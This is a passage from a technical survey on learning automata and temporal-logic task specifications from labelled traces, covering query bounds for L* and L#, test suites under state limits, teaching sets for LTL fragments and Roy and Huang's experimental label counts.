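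A thousand labels is a lot to ask of one person, and some of the traces are long. Vaandrager and colleagues show that the total number of steps in all the traces is at most on the order of *kmn*² + *nm* log *m*, which is about 17,000 here, ignoring the constant factor. The person could also say after every step whether the run would be acceptable if it ended there. Wissmann proves the same bound for L# with these fuller answers as with a single label per trace, so they don't improve the guarantee, though they might still save questions on particular rules.

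### Large alphabets and infinite traces

A letter is a combination of events that hold at the same step, so *p* events, or propositions, give up to *k* = 2ᵖ letters. The eight letters in the example correspond to three events. With the same ten states and 20-step counterexamples, the L# bound is 3,686 questions for five events and 112,806 for ten. Background knowledge can greatly reduce these numbers. If at most one of the ten events can hold at a time, there are only 11 letters, and the bound falls to 1,376.

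Many combinations also have the same effect. When the courier's three events can coincide, its rule still depends on only three kinds of step: those with a hazard, those with the goal and no hazard, and all others. Irie, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata*, use this by labelling transitions with conditions, such as "h holds", instead of single letters. Their learner generalises from a small sample of letters to conditions, and adds a letter to the sample when a counterexample shows that a condition is wrong. A sample sufficient for learning the rule, which they call the *essential input characters*, can be finite even when the alphabet is infinite.

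They prove that the number of equivalence queries grows at most linearly with the number of states. An earlier analysis of a related algorithm gave a quadratic bound. They also prove a lower bound, the first for symbolic automata as far as they know. In their experiments, the learner usually discovered states and letters together and needed far fewer queries than the upper bound allows. Because the learner finds missing letters through equivalence queries, a person teaching it labels fewer traces but may have to supply counterexamples for letters as well as states.

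Specifications for systems that run forever need infinite traces. A learner can't show an infinite trace in full, but it can describe one that eventually repeats, such as "charge, then alternate between the goal and the charger forever". Such traces are enough to tell apart any two rules that automata on infinite traces can express. *Efficient Learning of Weak Deterministic Büchi Automata* (Alluwaym, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies automata that can combine requirements of the form "this never happens" and "this happens at some point". These automata can't express "return to the goal again and again forever", but unlike more general automata on infinite traces, they have a unique smallest form that is easy to compute.

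The standard algorithm for such machines, by Maler and Pnueli, could need *n*² equivalence queries and on the order of *n*⁵ membership queries. Alluwaym and colleagues reduce these to *n* and the order of *n*². For each state, their learner stores a loop, a series of events that returns the machine to that state, and asks whether repeating it forever would be acceptable. Maler and Pnueli's algorithm had to search its table for loops and added every suffix of a counterexample as a new column. In the new algorithm, every counterexample yields a new state, as with finite traces.

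### How close the bounds are to the counting floor

The counting floor for automata depends on how many different rules *n* states can express. Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit derive upper and lower limits on this number in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*. With *k* letters, an automaton has *kn* transitions, each with *n* possible destinations, and each state is either accepting or not. Renaming the states other than the initial one doesn't change the rule, so there are at most 2ⁿ × *n*^(*kn*) / (*n* − 1)! rules. For the lower limit, they choose the transitions for one letter so that this letter alone distinguishes all the states. The transitions for the other letters can then lead anywhere, and every choice gives a different rule. There are therefore at least *f*(*n*) × *n*^((*k* − 1)*n*) rules, where *f*(*n*) is the number of one-letter rules that need exactly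 *n* states and is roughly *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹.

With three states and three letters, there are between 8,748 and 78,732 rules, so the counting floor is between 14 and 17 questions. With ten states and eight letters, it is between 245 and 258. With *n* states and *k* letters, the floor is close to (*k* − 1) × *n* × log₂ *n* when *n* is large. It can't be much smaller because of the lower limit, or much larger because of a bound in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026).

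For ten states and eight letters, the L# bound of 1,046 is thus about four times the floor. The ratio grows with *n*, since *kn*² increases faster than *kn* log *n*. The floor corresponds to finding each transition's destination by repeated halving, which takes about log₂ *n* questions per transition. L# compares two possible destinations at a time, and each answer may rule out only one.

The comparison is not exact, because the floor applies to yes/no answers and a counterexample can convey much more. A helpful teacher could pick very informative counterexamples, but the bounds have to hold for unhelpful teachers too. Chase and Freitag show that, in the worst case, the number of questions needed by any learner using both kinds is at least a fixed fraction of the Littlestone dimension.

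They also prove an upper bound for DFAs that doesn't depend on *m* at all. It comes from a procedure much like the majority vote behind the extended teaching dimension:

1. For every trace, the learner works out the Littlestone dimension of the candidates that accept it and of the candidates that reject it. If both are smaller than the dimension of the whole version space, it asks about that trace, and either answer lowers the dimension.
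2. If there is no such trace, one answer to each trace would leave the dimension unchanged. These answers together define a rule. If a DFA with at most *n* states can express the rule, the learner proposes it, and any counterexample lowers the dimension.
3. If the rule needs more states, there are *n* + 1 partial traces that all lead to different states. Each pair has a continuation that separates it, and the two resulting traces have different labels. No DFA with *n* states can match the labels of all these pairs, which involve at most *n*(*n* + 1) traces. The person's answer to at least one of them must therefore differ from the rule, and that answer lowers the dimension.

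The dimension can fall only a limited number of times. For two letters, the dimension is of the order *n* log *n*, which gives about *n* log *n* equivalence queries and *n*³ log *n* membership queries. In the example with ten states and eight letters, the dimension is at most 257 and the theorem's bound is 28,014 questions. This is lower than the L* bound once counterexamples are longer than about 33 steps. But the L# bound grows so slowly with *m* that it stays lower until counterexamples exceed 2^2,456 steps, so a bound that doesn't depend on *m* has no practical value for anyone who can run L#. The procedure would also be slow to compute, because it compares dimensions across an enormous class of candidates.

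### Without equivalence queries

All of these algorithms rely on equivalence queries, which lay people are likely to answer incorrectly. If the learner has only membership queries and no known limit on the number of states, it can never be sure of the rule. If the longest trace the person has labelled has 50 steps, a DFA with enough states could express another rule that agrees with the learner's hypothesis on every trace of up to 50 steps and differs on one trace of 51. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) credits this impossibility result to Edward Moore and adds that Angluin later proved that membership queries are enough when the learner knows *n*, but that it may need exponentially many.

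The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of states because of the one-trace family, in which each DFA accepts a single route. Accepting one route of length *L* takes *L* + 2 states, so a limit of *N* states allows *k*^(*N* − 2) different routes of length *N* − 2, and the learner may have to ask about every one.

Wissmann proves, also in Agda, that labeling traces and saying whether a proposed rule is right isn't enough for efficient learning if the person gives no counterexamples. For every polynomial in the number of states, there is a teacher who forces any learner to ask more questions than the polynomial allows. The teacher answers "no" to every trace and every proposed rule. Each "no" rules out at most one route, because it excludes either the trace asked about or the rule proposed. After 1,000 such answers about the courier's ten junctions, at least 24 of the 1,024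 routes are still possible. L* and L# therefore depend on counterexamples for their efficiency, as a yes-or-no verdict on a whole rule gives the learner little more information than a label on one trace.

Engineers who learn models of software have the same difficulty, since a program can't answer equivalence queries either. *Model Learning* (Ali, Sun and Zhao, 2019) describes the usual solution, in which a testing tool runs a finite set of traces on the program and compares the results with the hypothesis. Any mismatch is a counterexample. Random tests can make a hypothesis more credible, but a finite set of tests can prove it correct only if the number of states has a known limit.

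### Test suites under a state limit

Suppose the hypothesis has *n* states and the person's rule needs at most *N*. M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow each described, in the 1970s, a set of tests that is guaranteed to expose any mistake. Every test trace has three parts:

- an *opening* that leads to one of the hypothesis's states, with one opening per state;
- a *middle*, which is any series of 0 to *N* − *n* + 1 events;
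- an *ending* from a set that tells every two states of the hypothesis apart. At most *n* − 1 endings are needed, and one of them is the empty continuation.

If the person agrees with the hypothesis on all of these traces, the hypothesis is correct. The endings show that the *n* openings also lead to *n* different states in the person's machine, which leaves at most *N* − *n* others. Each of those that can be reached is at most *N* − *n* events away from one of the first *n*, because every event on a shortest route leads to a new state. The middles are therefore long enough to reach every state of the person's machine and to include every event from each one. The endings check that each of these transitions leads to the state that the hypothesis predicts. If they all do, the two machines give the same answer to every trace.

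There are *n* openings, 1 + *k* + … + *k*^(*N* − *n* + 1) middles and at most *n* − 1 endings. The longest middles make up most of the total, so the number of tests is on the order of *n*² × *k*^(*N* − *n* + 1). The table shows this figure for two cases, and the time the second would take at ten seconds per label.

| *N* − *n* | 3 states, 3 letters | 10 states, 8 letters | Labelling time for 10 states |
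|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 800 | 2.2 hours |
| 1 | 81 | 6,400 | 18 hours |
| 2 | 243 | 51,200 | 142 hours |
| 3 | 729 | 409,600 | 1,138 hours |

Each extra state that the limit allows multiplies the number of tests by *k*, or 2ᵖ. With ten propositions the factor is 1,024, so allowing even one spare state requires more tests than a person can check. When the limit is exact, the learner has few new questions to ask, because it already asked most of the test questions while building the hypothesis.

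The table covers only the final hypothesis. Early hypotheses have fewer states, so the gap to *N* is wider. If the limit is ten states and there are eight letters, fully testing a one-state hypothesis takes about 8¹⁰ traces, or roughly a billion. Asking about short traces first often exposes a bad hypothesis much sooner, but not in the one-trace family.

The courier's rule is one of the easy cases. Suppose the learner uses L#, has no equivalence queries, and knows that three states are enough. After seven labels, it has the same two-state hypothesis as before. The counterexample "h, g" is one of the six two-step traces still unlabelled, so the learner finds it within six more labels. After another four labels, it has found three different states and where every transition leads. By a theorem of Vaandrager and colleagues, no other machine with at most three states then fits the answers. The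 learner needs at most 17 labels in total, compared with 14 labels, two equivalence queries and a counterexample in the earlier run.

That proof holds only if the rule needs no more states than the limit. Suppose the person also objects to a run that visits the goal three times. The rule then needs four states, but none of the 17 traces contains three visits, so the person's answers would not change and the learner would stop with the wrong rule. With a limit of four states, the test suite would have included "g, g, g".

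## Which temporal formulas a finite set of labelled traces can identify

Without equivalence queries, a learner can't be sure it has the right automaton unless it knows a limit on the number of states. Some classes of temporal formulas need no such limit. Their formulas can be any length, yet each has a finite set of labelled traces that no other formula in the class fits. In other classes, no finite set of labelled traces is enough. The difference comes from the operators the formulas may use.

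In *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries*, Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2022) say that a set of positive and negative traces *uniquely characterises* a formula within a class if the formula fits the labels and every other formula in the class that fits them is equivalent to it. Such a set is a teaching set in Goldman and Kearns's sense. Every formula in a finite class has a finite teaching set, but a formula in an infinite class may not.

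A learner that asks only membership queries and must always be right can stop only when the traces it has asked about form a teaching set for the target, as in a finite class. If the target has no finite teaching set, the learner can never stop.

Fortin and colleagues study formulas that join requirements with "and" but never use "or" or "not". Most of their results concern *path-shaped* formulas, which describe a series of steps. Each step has a set of events that must hold together, and an operator links it to the next. For example, F (c ∧ X (g ∧ F h)) requires a charge, the goal at the next step, and a hazard at that step or later. The formula F c ∧ F g is not path-shaped, because it has two branches and doesn't specify their order.

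### Charging at the goal

Suppose there is a charger at the goal, so the courier can charge (c) and be at the goal (g) in the same step. The person wants the courier to charge at the goal at least once, which is F (c ∧ g). Fortin and colleagues show that no finite set of labelled traces identifies this rule, even among path-shaped formulas whose only temporal operator is "eventually".

The rival formulas are long alternations such as F (c ∧ F (g ∧ F (c ∧ F g))). This one requires a charge, then the goal, then a charge again, then the goal again, where "then" means "at the same step or later". A single step with both c and g satisfies the whole chain, however long it is. Every trace the person accepts therefore satisfies every rival, so positive labels rule out none of them.

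Negative labels rule out only the short chains. For example, a rejected trace might have six steps and a chain seven requirements, alternating between c and g. To satisfy the chain, the trace must meet the requirements in order, without going back. Because there are more requirements than steps, two neighbouring requirements would have to fall on the same step, making it a c+g step. A rejected trace has no such step, so it violates the chain as well as the target.

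If the longest negative trace has *m* steps, a chain with *m* + 1 requirements fits every label. It is still a different rule, because it accepts a long enough run of "c, g, c, g, …".

### What a size limit restores

If the learner knows that the target is path-shaped and has size at most *n*, three traces identify F (c ∧ g):

- "c+g": yes
- "–, c+g": yes
- "c, g, c, g, …", with *n* repetitions of the pair: no

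The first trace has events at only one step. A formula that accepts it can require only c and g, and can't use "next" to reach an event. The second trace shows that the formula requires nothing at the first step. The third is long enough to satisfy every remaining formula of the permitted size that requires c and g one at a time. The person rejects this trace, so the formula must require both at the same step. A c+g step then meets all its other requirements, so the formula is equivalent to F (c ∧ g).

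Only the length of the negative trace depends on the limit on formula size. For formulas of size up to 20, the person has to judge a trace of 40 steps, which is tedious but not difficult. Fortin and colleagues prove that every path-shaped formula built from "next" and "eventually" has a teaching set of polynomial size once a limit is known. For automata, a limit on the number of states helps much less, because the test suites can still grow exponentially.

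Some formulas in this class need no limit. Fortin and colleagues call them *safe* and prove that they are exactly the ones with finite teaching sets, and that these sets have polynomial size. After simplification, a safe formula never requires two or more events together at an isolated step, meaning one that no "next" links to a neighbour, except at the first step of the trace.

The rule F (c ∧ X (c ∧ g)), "charge, and at the next step charge at the goal", is safe although it contains c ∧ g. Two positive and two negative traces identify it:

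| Trace | Label |
|---|---|
| "c, c+g" | yes |
| "–, c, c+g" | yes |
| "–, –, c+g" | no |
| "–, c, c, g, c+g" | no |

The last trace contains everything a weaker rival could require: two charges in a row, a charge followed by the goal, and later a charge at the goal. It lacks only a charge immediately before the c+g step. Because the rule requires that charge, a negative trace can include a c+g step without one. That step satisfies alternations of every length, so a single negative trace rules them all out. No negative trace for F (c ∧ g) can include a c+g step, because any trace with one satisfies the formula.

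### Requiring a strictly later step

Changing the operator slightly has the same effect as limiting formula size. "Strictly later p" is true if p holds at some step after the current one, so it is equivalent to X F p. Fortin and colleagues prove that every path-shaped formula built from "next" and "strictly later" has a teaching set of polynomial size, even with no limit on the size of the formulas it must be distinguished from.

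Their example is the rule "strictly later, c and g together". Again, two positive and two negative traces are enough:

| Trace | Label | Rivals it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "–, c+g" | yes | any that require an event at the first step, or after the second |
| "–, –, c+g" | yes | any that require the events exactly at the second step |
| "–, c" | no | those that require only c, or nothing |
| "–, g" | no | those that require only g |

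Each requirement in an alternation now needs its own step. The trace "–, c+g" has events in only one step, so it violates every alternation, and a single "yes" label on it rules them all out. Whether labels can identify a rule also depends on the other candidates. If they may use "eventually" as well as "strictly later", the old alternations return and the same rule again has no finite teaching set.

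For longer formulas, the construction starts with a positive trace that has wide gaps wherever the formula allows them. For each gap, it adds a positive trace in which that gap is as narrow as allowed and a negative trace in which it is too narrow. Each of the other negative traces omits one event or separates two steps that must be consecutive. The number of traces grows roughly in proportion to the formula's length. For ten single events that must happen in order, the set has about 30 traces.

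### "Until"

Fortin and colleagues use a strict version of "until", in which the second condition must hold at a later step and the first at every step in between. In their path-shaped formulas, the first condition is either a set of events or "false", which allows no steps in between. "False until g" therefore means "next g".

A finite set of labelled traces can identify these formulas only if the list of event names is fixed. Otherwise, for any event x that appears in none of the traces, "x until g" gives every trace the same label as "next g". If c and g are the only events, the acceptable trace "–, g" and the unacceptable trace "c+g, c, g" are enough to identify "next g".

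With a fixed list, every path-shaped "until" formula has a finite teaching set, but the general proof only gives a set of exponential size. Fortin and colleagues obtain polynomial size for formulas they call *peerless*, in which each "until" either allows no wait or has two sets of events, neither containing the other. For example, "c until g" is peerless, but "c until c and g together" is not, because a step with both c and g could be part of the wait or its end. Fortin and colleagues give examples of formulas with this ambiguity that only traces of particular and quite different shapes can distinguish. They leave open whether all path-shaped "until" formulas have teaching sets of polynomial size.

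Allowing an "until" inside the condition for the wait can mean that no finite teaching set exists. One rival of "next g" lets g come later than the next step, provided that at every step of the wait g also holds exactly *n* + 1 steps later. A trace of at most *n* steps is too short to meet that condition, so the two rules agree on it. For any finite set of traces, we can choose *n* to be the length of the longest trace, and the set then cannot distinguish "next g" from this rival.

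### Branches

Path-shaped formulas can't express "visit both depots, in either order". If the class allows such branches but uses only "next", "strictly later" and "and", every formula still has a finite teaching set, though it can be enormous. The learner shows a trace of *n* + 1 steps in which every event holds at every step. A formula with more than *n* nested operators needs a longer trace, so if the person accepts this one, that formula is ruled out and only finitely many different formulas remain.

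Branches don't always cause this. If the courier must visit ten depots in any order, two positive traces that visit them in opposite orders rule out every rival that fixes the order of two depots. The difficulty comes with longer branches. In an example from Fortin and colleagues, which we can retell with three depots, the target has three branches, each a list of visits to make in order, with anything in between:

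- 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3
- 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3
- 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2

Each rival adds the requirement to visit the three depots in one particular order, such as 2, 1, 3. To rule it out, the learner needs an acceptable run that never visits them in that order. One such run makes the visits on the second list, then those on the first, then those on the third. Depot 2 first appears in the middle part, the next visit to depot 1 is in the last part, and no visit to depot 3 follows. But any acceptable run that avoids one order contains all the others and so rules out only one rival, which means that identifying the target requires a separate positive trace for each of the six orders. With ten depots, the formula lists 900 visits, and identifying it requires at least 3,628,800 positive traces.

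Limiting the number of branches doesn't prevent this. Fortin and colleagues construct formulas with two branches and four event names that need exponentially many positive traces. They show that a polynomial-size set of traces is enough when all branches have the same number of steps and either the number of branches is limited or each step of the target requires a single event. The branches of each rival must also be equal in length. The depot example already has equal branches, but its rivals add a shorter branch, so this restriction would exclude them.

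### From teaching sets to a learner

Finite teaching sets are necessary for learning from membership queries, and they are sufficient if the learner can compute them. The learner goes through the formulas from smallest to largest, computes a teaching set for each, and asks the person about the traces in it. If all the answers for a teaching set match its formula, that formula is the target. Even if each teaching set is small, the learner may go through exponentially many formulas before it reaches the right one.

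Fortin and colleagues give a faster method for path-shaped formulas with "next" and "strictly later", which takes polynomial time. Here is a simplified run for the rule "strictly later, c and g together", when the possible events are c, g and h:

1. The learner shows a one-step trace in which all three events hold. The person says no. It shows a two-step trace of the same kind, and the person says yes. Each temporal operator needs a further step, so the formula has exactly one.
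2. The learner removes the six events from the accepted trace one at a time, and puts an event back if the person objects. Six labels later, "–, c+g" is left.
3. The learner shows "–, –, c+g". The person accepts it, so the operator is "strictly later" and not "next".

This takes nine labels, whereas a teacher who knows the rule needs four. The answers in step 1 also limit the size of the target, because a path-shaped formula with one operator and three event names can have at most six demands. The learner therefore doesn't have to be told the size.

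With "eventually" in place of "strictly later", the learner can infer little about the target's size from the all-events trace, since a single step can satisfy a chain of any length. Suppose the learner has found that "c+g" is acceptable and wants to know whether the rule is F (c ∧ g) or an alternation. It can show "c, g", then "c, g, c, g", and so on. If the rule is an alternation, the person will eventually say yes. If it is F (c ∧ g), the person will say no every time, and the learner can't tell whether a longer trace would get a yes. If the learner knows the target's size, it knows when the trace is long enough to decide. Fortin and colleagues therefore prove polynomial-time learning for the whole class of path-shaped formulas with "next" and "eventually" only for a learner that knows the target's size in advance. For safe formulas the learner doesn't need to know the size, because the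 person will always say yes eventually. They leave open whether the "until" formulas can be learned in polynomial time.

The all-events traces are constructed examples of the kind that worried Dasgupta. A run in which the courier charges, arrives and crosses a hazard in the same step may be physically impossible.

### Background knowledge

Facts about the world can make different formulas equivalent, which leaves fewer to tell apart. If the courier can only dock at the goal, "dock and be at the goal at the same step" means the same as "dock", and so do the alternations of docking and being at the goal.

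Jung, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Queries Mediated by an Ontology*, work out when the earlier results still hold given such background knowledge. They assume that the background facts hold at all times and don't refer to time. Each step of a formula can describe objects and their relations, such as a parcel and its recipient, instead of just listing events. If these descriptions have finite teaching sets given the background facts, and the language of those facts meets a technical condition, then the safe temporal formulas built from the descriptions also have finite teaching sets.

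The size of the sets depends on how expressive the language for stating facts is. Some simple languages keep it polynomial, but Jung and colleagues obtain exponential size for a richer one. Polynomial bounds on the number of membership queries also carry over to safe formulas with "next" and "eventually". The result for peerless "until" formulas needs a stronger assumption about the descriptions, and Jung and colleagues don't know how to turn those teaching sets into an efficient learner.

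### The full logic

ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, settle the question for every choice from a list of nine operators: "until", "eventually", "strictly later", "next", "and", "or", "not", and the constants "true" and "false". With at least two event names and at least one temporal operator, every formula has a finite teaching set only if the choice falls within one of these six groups:

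1. "strictly later", "next", "and", "true"
2. "eventually", "or", "true", "false"
3. "eventually", "not", "true", "false"
4. "eventually", "strictly later", "next", "true"
5. "next", "not"
6. "strictly later", "not"

Only the first group can require two things at once, which most tasks need. The second and third can express only finitely many rules for a given list of events. Ten Cate and colleagues also correct Fortin and colleagues, who had included "false" in a result like the one for the first group. If "false" is allowed, the target may be the rule that rejects everything, and no finite set of traces can separate that rule from all the rules of the form "g holds exactly *n* steps from now".

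The other combinations fail for similar reasons. In each row below, any finite set of labels that fits the target also fits a long enough formula from the last column.

| Operators | Target | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| eventually, and | F (c ∧ g) | F (c ∧ F (g ∧ F (c ∧ …))) |
| next, or | g | g ∨ X X … X g |
| eventually, and, not | g ∧ ¬g | g ∧ F (¬g ∧ F (g ∧ …)) |
| until | (c U h) U (c U g) | c U (h U (c U (h U … g))) |

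The last row uses the ordinary "until", which allows the second condition to hold immediately. The target means that the courier charges or crosses a hazard at every step until it reaches the goal. Each rival also limits how often the courier may switch between the two, and a finite set of traces contains only finitely many switches. The published proof uses the target (c U h) U g, which doesn't quite work because it rejects "c, g" while all the rivals accept it. Labelling that one trace therefore separates the target from every rival. Adding the final c repairs the argument.

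If the class contains every LTLf formula, no formula has a finite teaching set. For any formula and any finite set of labelled traces, we can change whether the formula accepts one trace longer than any of the labelled ones. LTLf can describe a single trace exactly, so the result is another LTLf formula that fits the same labels. In *Characterising Modal Formulas with Examples*, ten Cate and Koudijs (2023) found that no formula has a finite teaching set in the full language of modal logic either. Modal logic is a relative of temporal logic whose examples are graphs that can branch. If modal formulas can't use "not", "true" or "false", every formula has a finite teaching set, but this no longer holds if either constant is allowed.

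Richer examples can replace infinitely many ordinary ones. An endless run "c, g, c, g, …" satisfies every alternation but not F (c ∧ g), so a single "no" to it rules out all the alternations. Endless runs aren't enough for some more deeply nested rules, so ten Cate and colleagues also use *transfinite* traces, which continue after an infinite stretch. Jung and colleagues credit this extension to Patrik Sestic, who co-wrote the 2026 paper. With transfinite traces, every formula built from "strictly later", "and", "or" and the two constants has a finite teaching set, although the construction can make the set doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

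Nobody can watch a transfinite run, so ten Cate and colleagues translate these traces into finite patterns that stand for whole families of runs. Two patterns identify F (c ∧ g) among all LTLf formulas over c and g. One covers every run with a c+g step, all of which are acceptable, and the other covers every run without one, none of which are. Together these patterns amount to the rule itself, so confirming them is much closer to answering an equivalence query than to labelling a trace.

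A learner can also find the right formula without being able to prove that it is right. Suppose it keeps all LTLf formulas in a fixed list and always proposes the first one that fits the labels. Only finitely many formulas precede the target, and for each one that isn't equivalent to the target, there is a label that rules it out. After a suitable finite set of labels, the learner proposes the target or an equivalent formula, and further correct labels never change that proposal. The learner can't tell from the labels when this has happened, because longer formulas that aren't equivalent to the target always fit them too.

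### Choosing the operators

Two labels were enough to identify "reach the goal and never cross a hazard", F g ∧ G ¬h, among the courier's four rules. If the candidates are all formulas built from "eventually", "and" and "not", no finite number of labels is enough. One of these formulas also forbids the courier from arriving at the goal and leaving it again more than a thousand times, and another sets the limit at a million. Nobody is likely to want such a rule, but a label can exclude it only if the run is long enough to exceed the limit.

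The designers therefore decide whether labels can identify the rule when they choose the operators, before the person answers any questions. If the task is a sequence of things to do, path-shaped formulas with "next" and "strictly later" may be enough, and the learner can then identify the rule without a size limit. If the designers need free combinations of goals and prohibitions, they have to limit the candidates in some other way. Roy and Huang limit size and depth, which gives every candidate a finite teaching set. Their learner doesn't know the target's size or depth, though, so it can identify the target exactly only if the limits are large enough.

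## How many trace labels learners have needed in experiments

In experiments, learners have needed far fewer labels than the millions it could in principle take to identify one formula among several million. The most detailed counts come from Roy and Huang, whose learner identified all 36 of its test formulas. It averaged 16.2 labels with unrestricted traces and 12.5 when it could show only runs that were possible in a simulated world. A program supplied the labels, as in almost every experiment of this kind.

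### Comparing a hypothesis with its rivals

The learner keeps one formula as its hypothesis and looks for traces that might refute it:

1. It collects labels for ten random traces.
2. It lists the formulas that fit these labels, starting with the smallest size for which there are any, and makes one of them its hypothesis.
3. It takes another formula from the list, called a *rival*, and searches for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects.
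4. If there is no such trace, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
5. If there is one, the learner asks about it. The answer contradicts either the hypothesis or the rival. If it contradicts the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis. The learner also drops every other formula on the list that the answer contradicts.
6. When it can't distinguish the hypothesis from any remaining rival, it adds the formulas of the next size that fit all the labels so far. It continues in this way until it reaches the size limit.

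To find a separating trace, the learner first tries a stock of short ones. With three event names and no restriction on what can happen, the stock contains all 4,681 traces of up to four steps. If none of them works, the learner reads longer traces one step at a time, rewriting both formulas after each step to express what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, suppose the hypothesis is "c until g" and the rival is "eventually g". If nothing happens at the first step and g holds at the second, the first step rules out the hypothesis and the second satisfies the rival. The trace "–, g" therefore separates them, and no shorter trace does. Only finitely many pairs of rewritten formulas can arise, so if the learner has tried them all without finding a difference, the two original formulas are equivalent.

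Roy and Huang illustrate the method with a robot that must make a delivery after each pickup before it picks up anything else. At one point, the learner's hypothesis requires a delivery after every pickup but allows other pickups in between, and the rival hypothesis is the target. The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" separates the two. The simulated teacher rejects it, so the learner adopts the target as its hypothesis. The learner cannot yet confirm that this is the target, so it continues until no rival is left. The run takes 16 labels, including two provided at the start, with a hint that every pickup needs a delivery. Without the hint, it takes 20.

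Each answer rules out either the hypothesis or the rival, so the worst-case bound of *N* − 1 questions applies after the initial sample. The learner is guaranteed to end with the target only if the answers are correct and the limits on size and depth are large enough. It must also compare the hypothesis with every rival and find a separating trace whenever one exists.

### Runs that can actually happen

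A learner that may show any trace can ask about impossible ones, such as a taxi delivering a passenger it never picked up. Roy and Huang avoid such questions by giving the learner a model of the environment, a finite set of states with the actions that lead from one to another. The learner then searches for separating traces only among the runs the model allows.

Two formulas are *equivalent relative to an environment* if they agree on every run that is possible there. In the taxi world, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually have the passenger in the taxi, and then deliver them" are equivalent in this sense, because every delivery requires a pickup. No feasible question can separate them, so the learner may return either. Roy and Huang prove the same worst-case bound as before, except that it counts only candidates that differ on some feasible run. That number is never larger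 than before and may be much smaller.

The result holds only for the environment in which the formula was learned. If the robot later works somewhere with other possible runs, two formulas that used to be equivalent may classify some of those runs differently, and the old labels can't be used to determine which formula the person meant. The proof also requires the learner to search all feasible runs. If it only samples them, it may miss a run that distinguishes two formulas.

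### Sixteen labels for millions of formulas

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 20 formulas over unrestricted traces and 16 in four small grid worlds. In Office world, a robot visits places such as a coffee machine and an office, sometimes while avoiding plants. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger and delivers them. The other two worlds are versions of DoorKey, where the robot needs a key to open a door on the way to its goal. Most target formulas follow patterns that engineers often use, such as "eventually a" or "whenever a happens, b happens later". The simulated teacher evaluated the target formula on each trace and never made a mistake.

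The learner also had the target's size to within one, because its search was limited to formulas at most one unit larger than the target. Each target had five runs with different random seeds, for 100 runs with free traces and 80 in environments. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found the target or an equivalent formula in all 180 runs.

| Target size | Labels, free traces (range) | Labels, environments (range) | Formulas generated, free traces | log₂ of that number |
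|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 (10–13) | 8.7 (5–11) | 200 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 11.4 (10–13) | 10.5 (7–13) | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 15.7 (10–20) | 14.0 (9–21) | 55,800 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 18.6 (14–22) | 18.4 (17–19) | 536,000 | 19.0 |
| 7 | 20.9 (13–32) | none tested | 3,944,000 | 21.9 |

These counts include the ten initial traces, but some environment runs have totals as low as five, which is possible only if repeated traces count once. Random runs in these worlds often look alike because many steps involve none of the named events. Subtracting ten from the average of 12.5 gives the 2.5 learner-chosen questions that Roy and Huang report, but the true number is probably higher because some runs counted fewer than ten initial traces.

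From the smallest targets to the largest, the list of formulas grew almost 20,000-fold, but the number of labels only doubled. The worst-case bound for the largest targets could be close to four million questions, but no run used more than 32. The average number of labels was close to the counting floor, log₂ *N*, as if each label had removed about half of the remaining candidates.

That agreement is partly a coincidence. The list contains many equivalent formulas, so the true *N* is smaller than the number in the table. This lowers both the floor and the worst-case bound by an unknown amount. The floor also applies only to the hardest target, or to the average over all candidates when they are equally likely. The test targets are neither the hardest target nor the full set of candidates, so a single run can finish below the floor, as the size-7 run with 13 labels probably did. For the smallest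 targets, nearly all the labels come from the fixed initial sample, and a learner that chose its questions from the start might have needed fewer.

The growth in labels with target size is also hard to interpret, because the size limit grew with the target. "Eventually a" had only about 200 competing formulas. If the learner had known only that the target's size was at most eight, it would have had to separate "eventually a" from millions of formulas and might have needed more labels. Someone teaching a real robot is unlikely to know the size of their rule.

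The low counts are consistent with the hard families described earlier. The size limit of eight excludes a formula that lists the turns of a single ten-junction route, which is much larger. Roy and Huang also chose common patterns rather than looking for the targets in each class that need the most questions.

### The order of the questions

In the main results, the learner compared its hypothesis with the smallest rivals first. Roy and Huang also tried three other orders. Two used 200 random traces to estimate how often each rival disagreed with the hypothesis. One of these started with the rival that disagreed least often, and the other with the rival that disagreed most often. The third order, called *split*, is a limited form of greedy splitting. For each rival, the learner finds the first short trace that separates it from the hypothesis, then starts with the rival whose trace divides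 the remaining candidates most evenly.

The order made little difference as long as the learner compared all rivals. The averages ranged from 15.7 to 16.2 labels on free traces and from 12.2 to 12.5 in environments. Split was best on free traces, but it saved only half a label compared with the worst order. Ten of the labels were for random traces under every order, so Split saved about 8% of the questions the learner could choose. The experiments therefore don't show how much greedy splitting would save if the learner used it for every question.

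### Stopping after three rivals

Comparing every rival takes computing time, so Roy and Huang tested a shortcut. In each round, the learner considered only the first three rivals in its order and stopped adding questions for that formula size if all three were equivalent to the hypothesis. The order of the rivals mattered a great deal under this rule.

| Order of rivals | Free traces: targets found with three rivals | Labels with three / all | Environments: targets found with three rivals | Labels with three / all |
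|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 92 of 100 | 15.5 / 16.2 | 40 of 80 | 8.7 / 12.5 |
| Closest first | 64 of 100 | 13.5 / 15.9 | 40 of 80 | 8.6 / 12.2 |
| Farthest first | 100 of 100 | 16.1 / 16.1 | 41 of 80 | 9.5 / 12.5 |
| Split | 100 of 100 | 15.7 / 15.7 | 64 of 80 | 10.6 / 12.4 |

Every failure happened because the three rivals gave the learner nothing to ask about, although others further down the list did. Closest-first order makes this likely because the formulas that seem closest to the hypothesis are often the same rule written differently. The low label count for closest-first order on free traces comes partly from the 36 runs that stopped too early.

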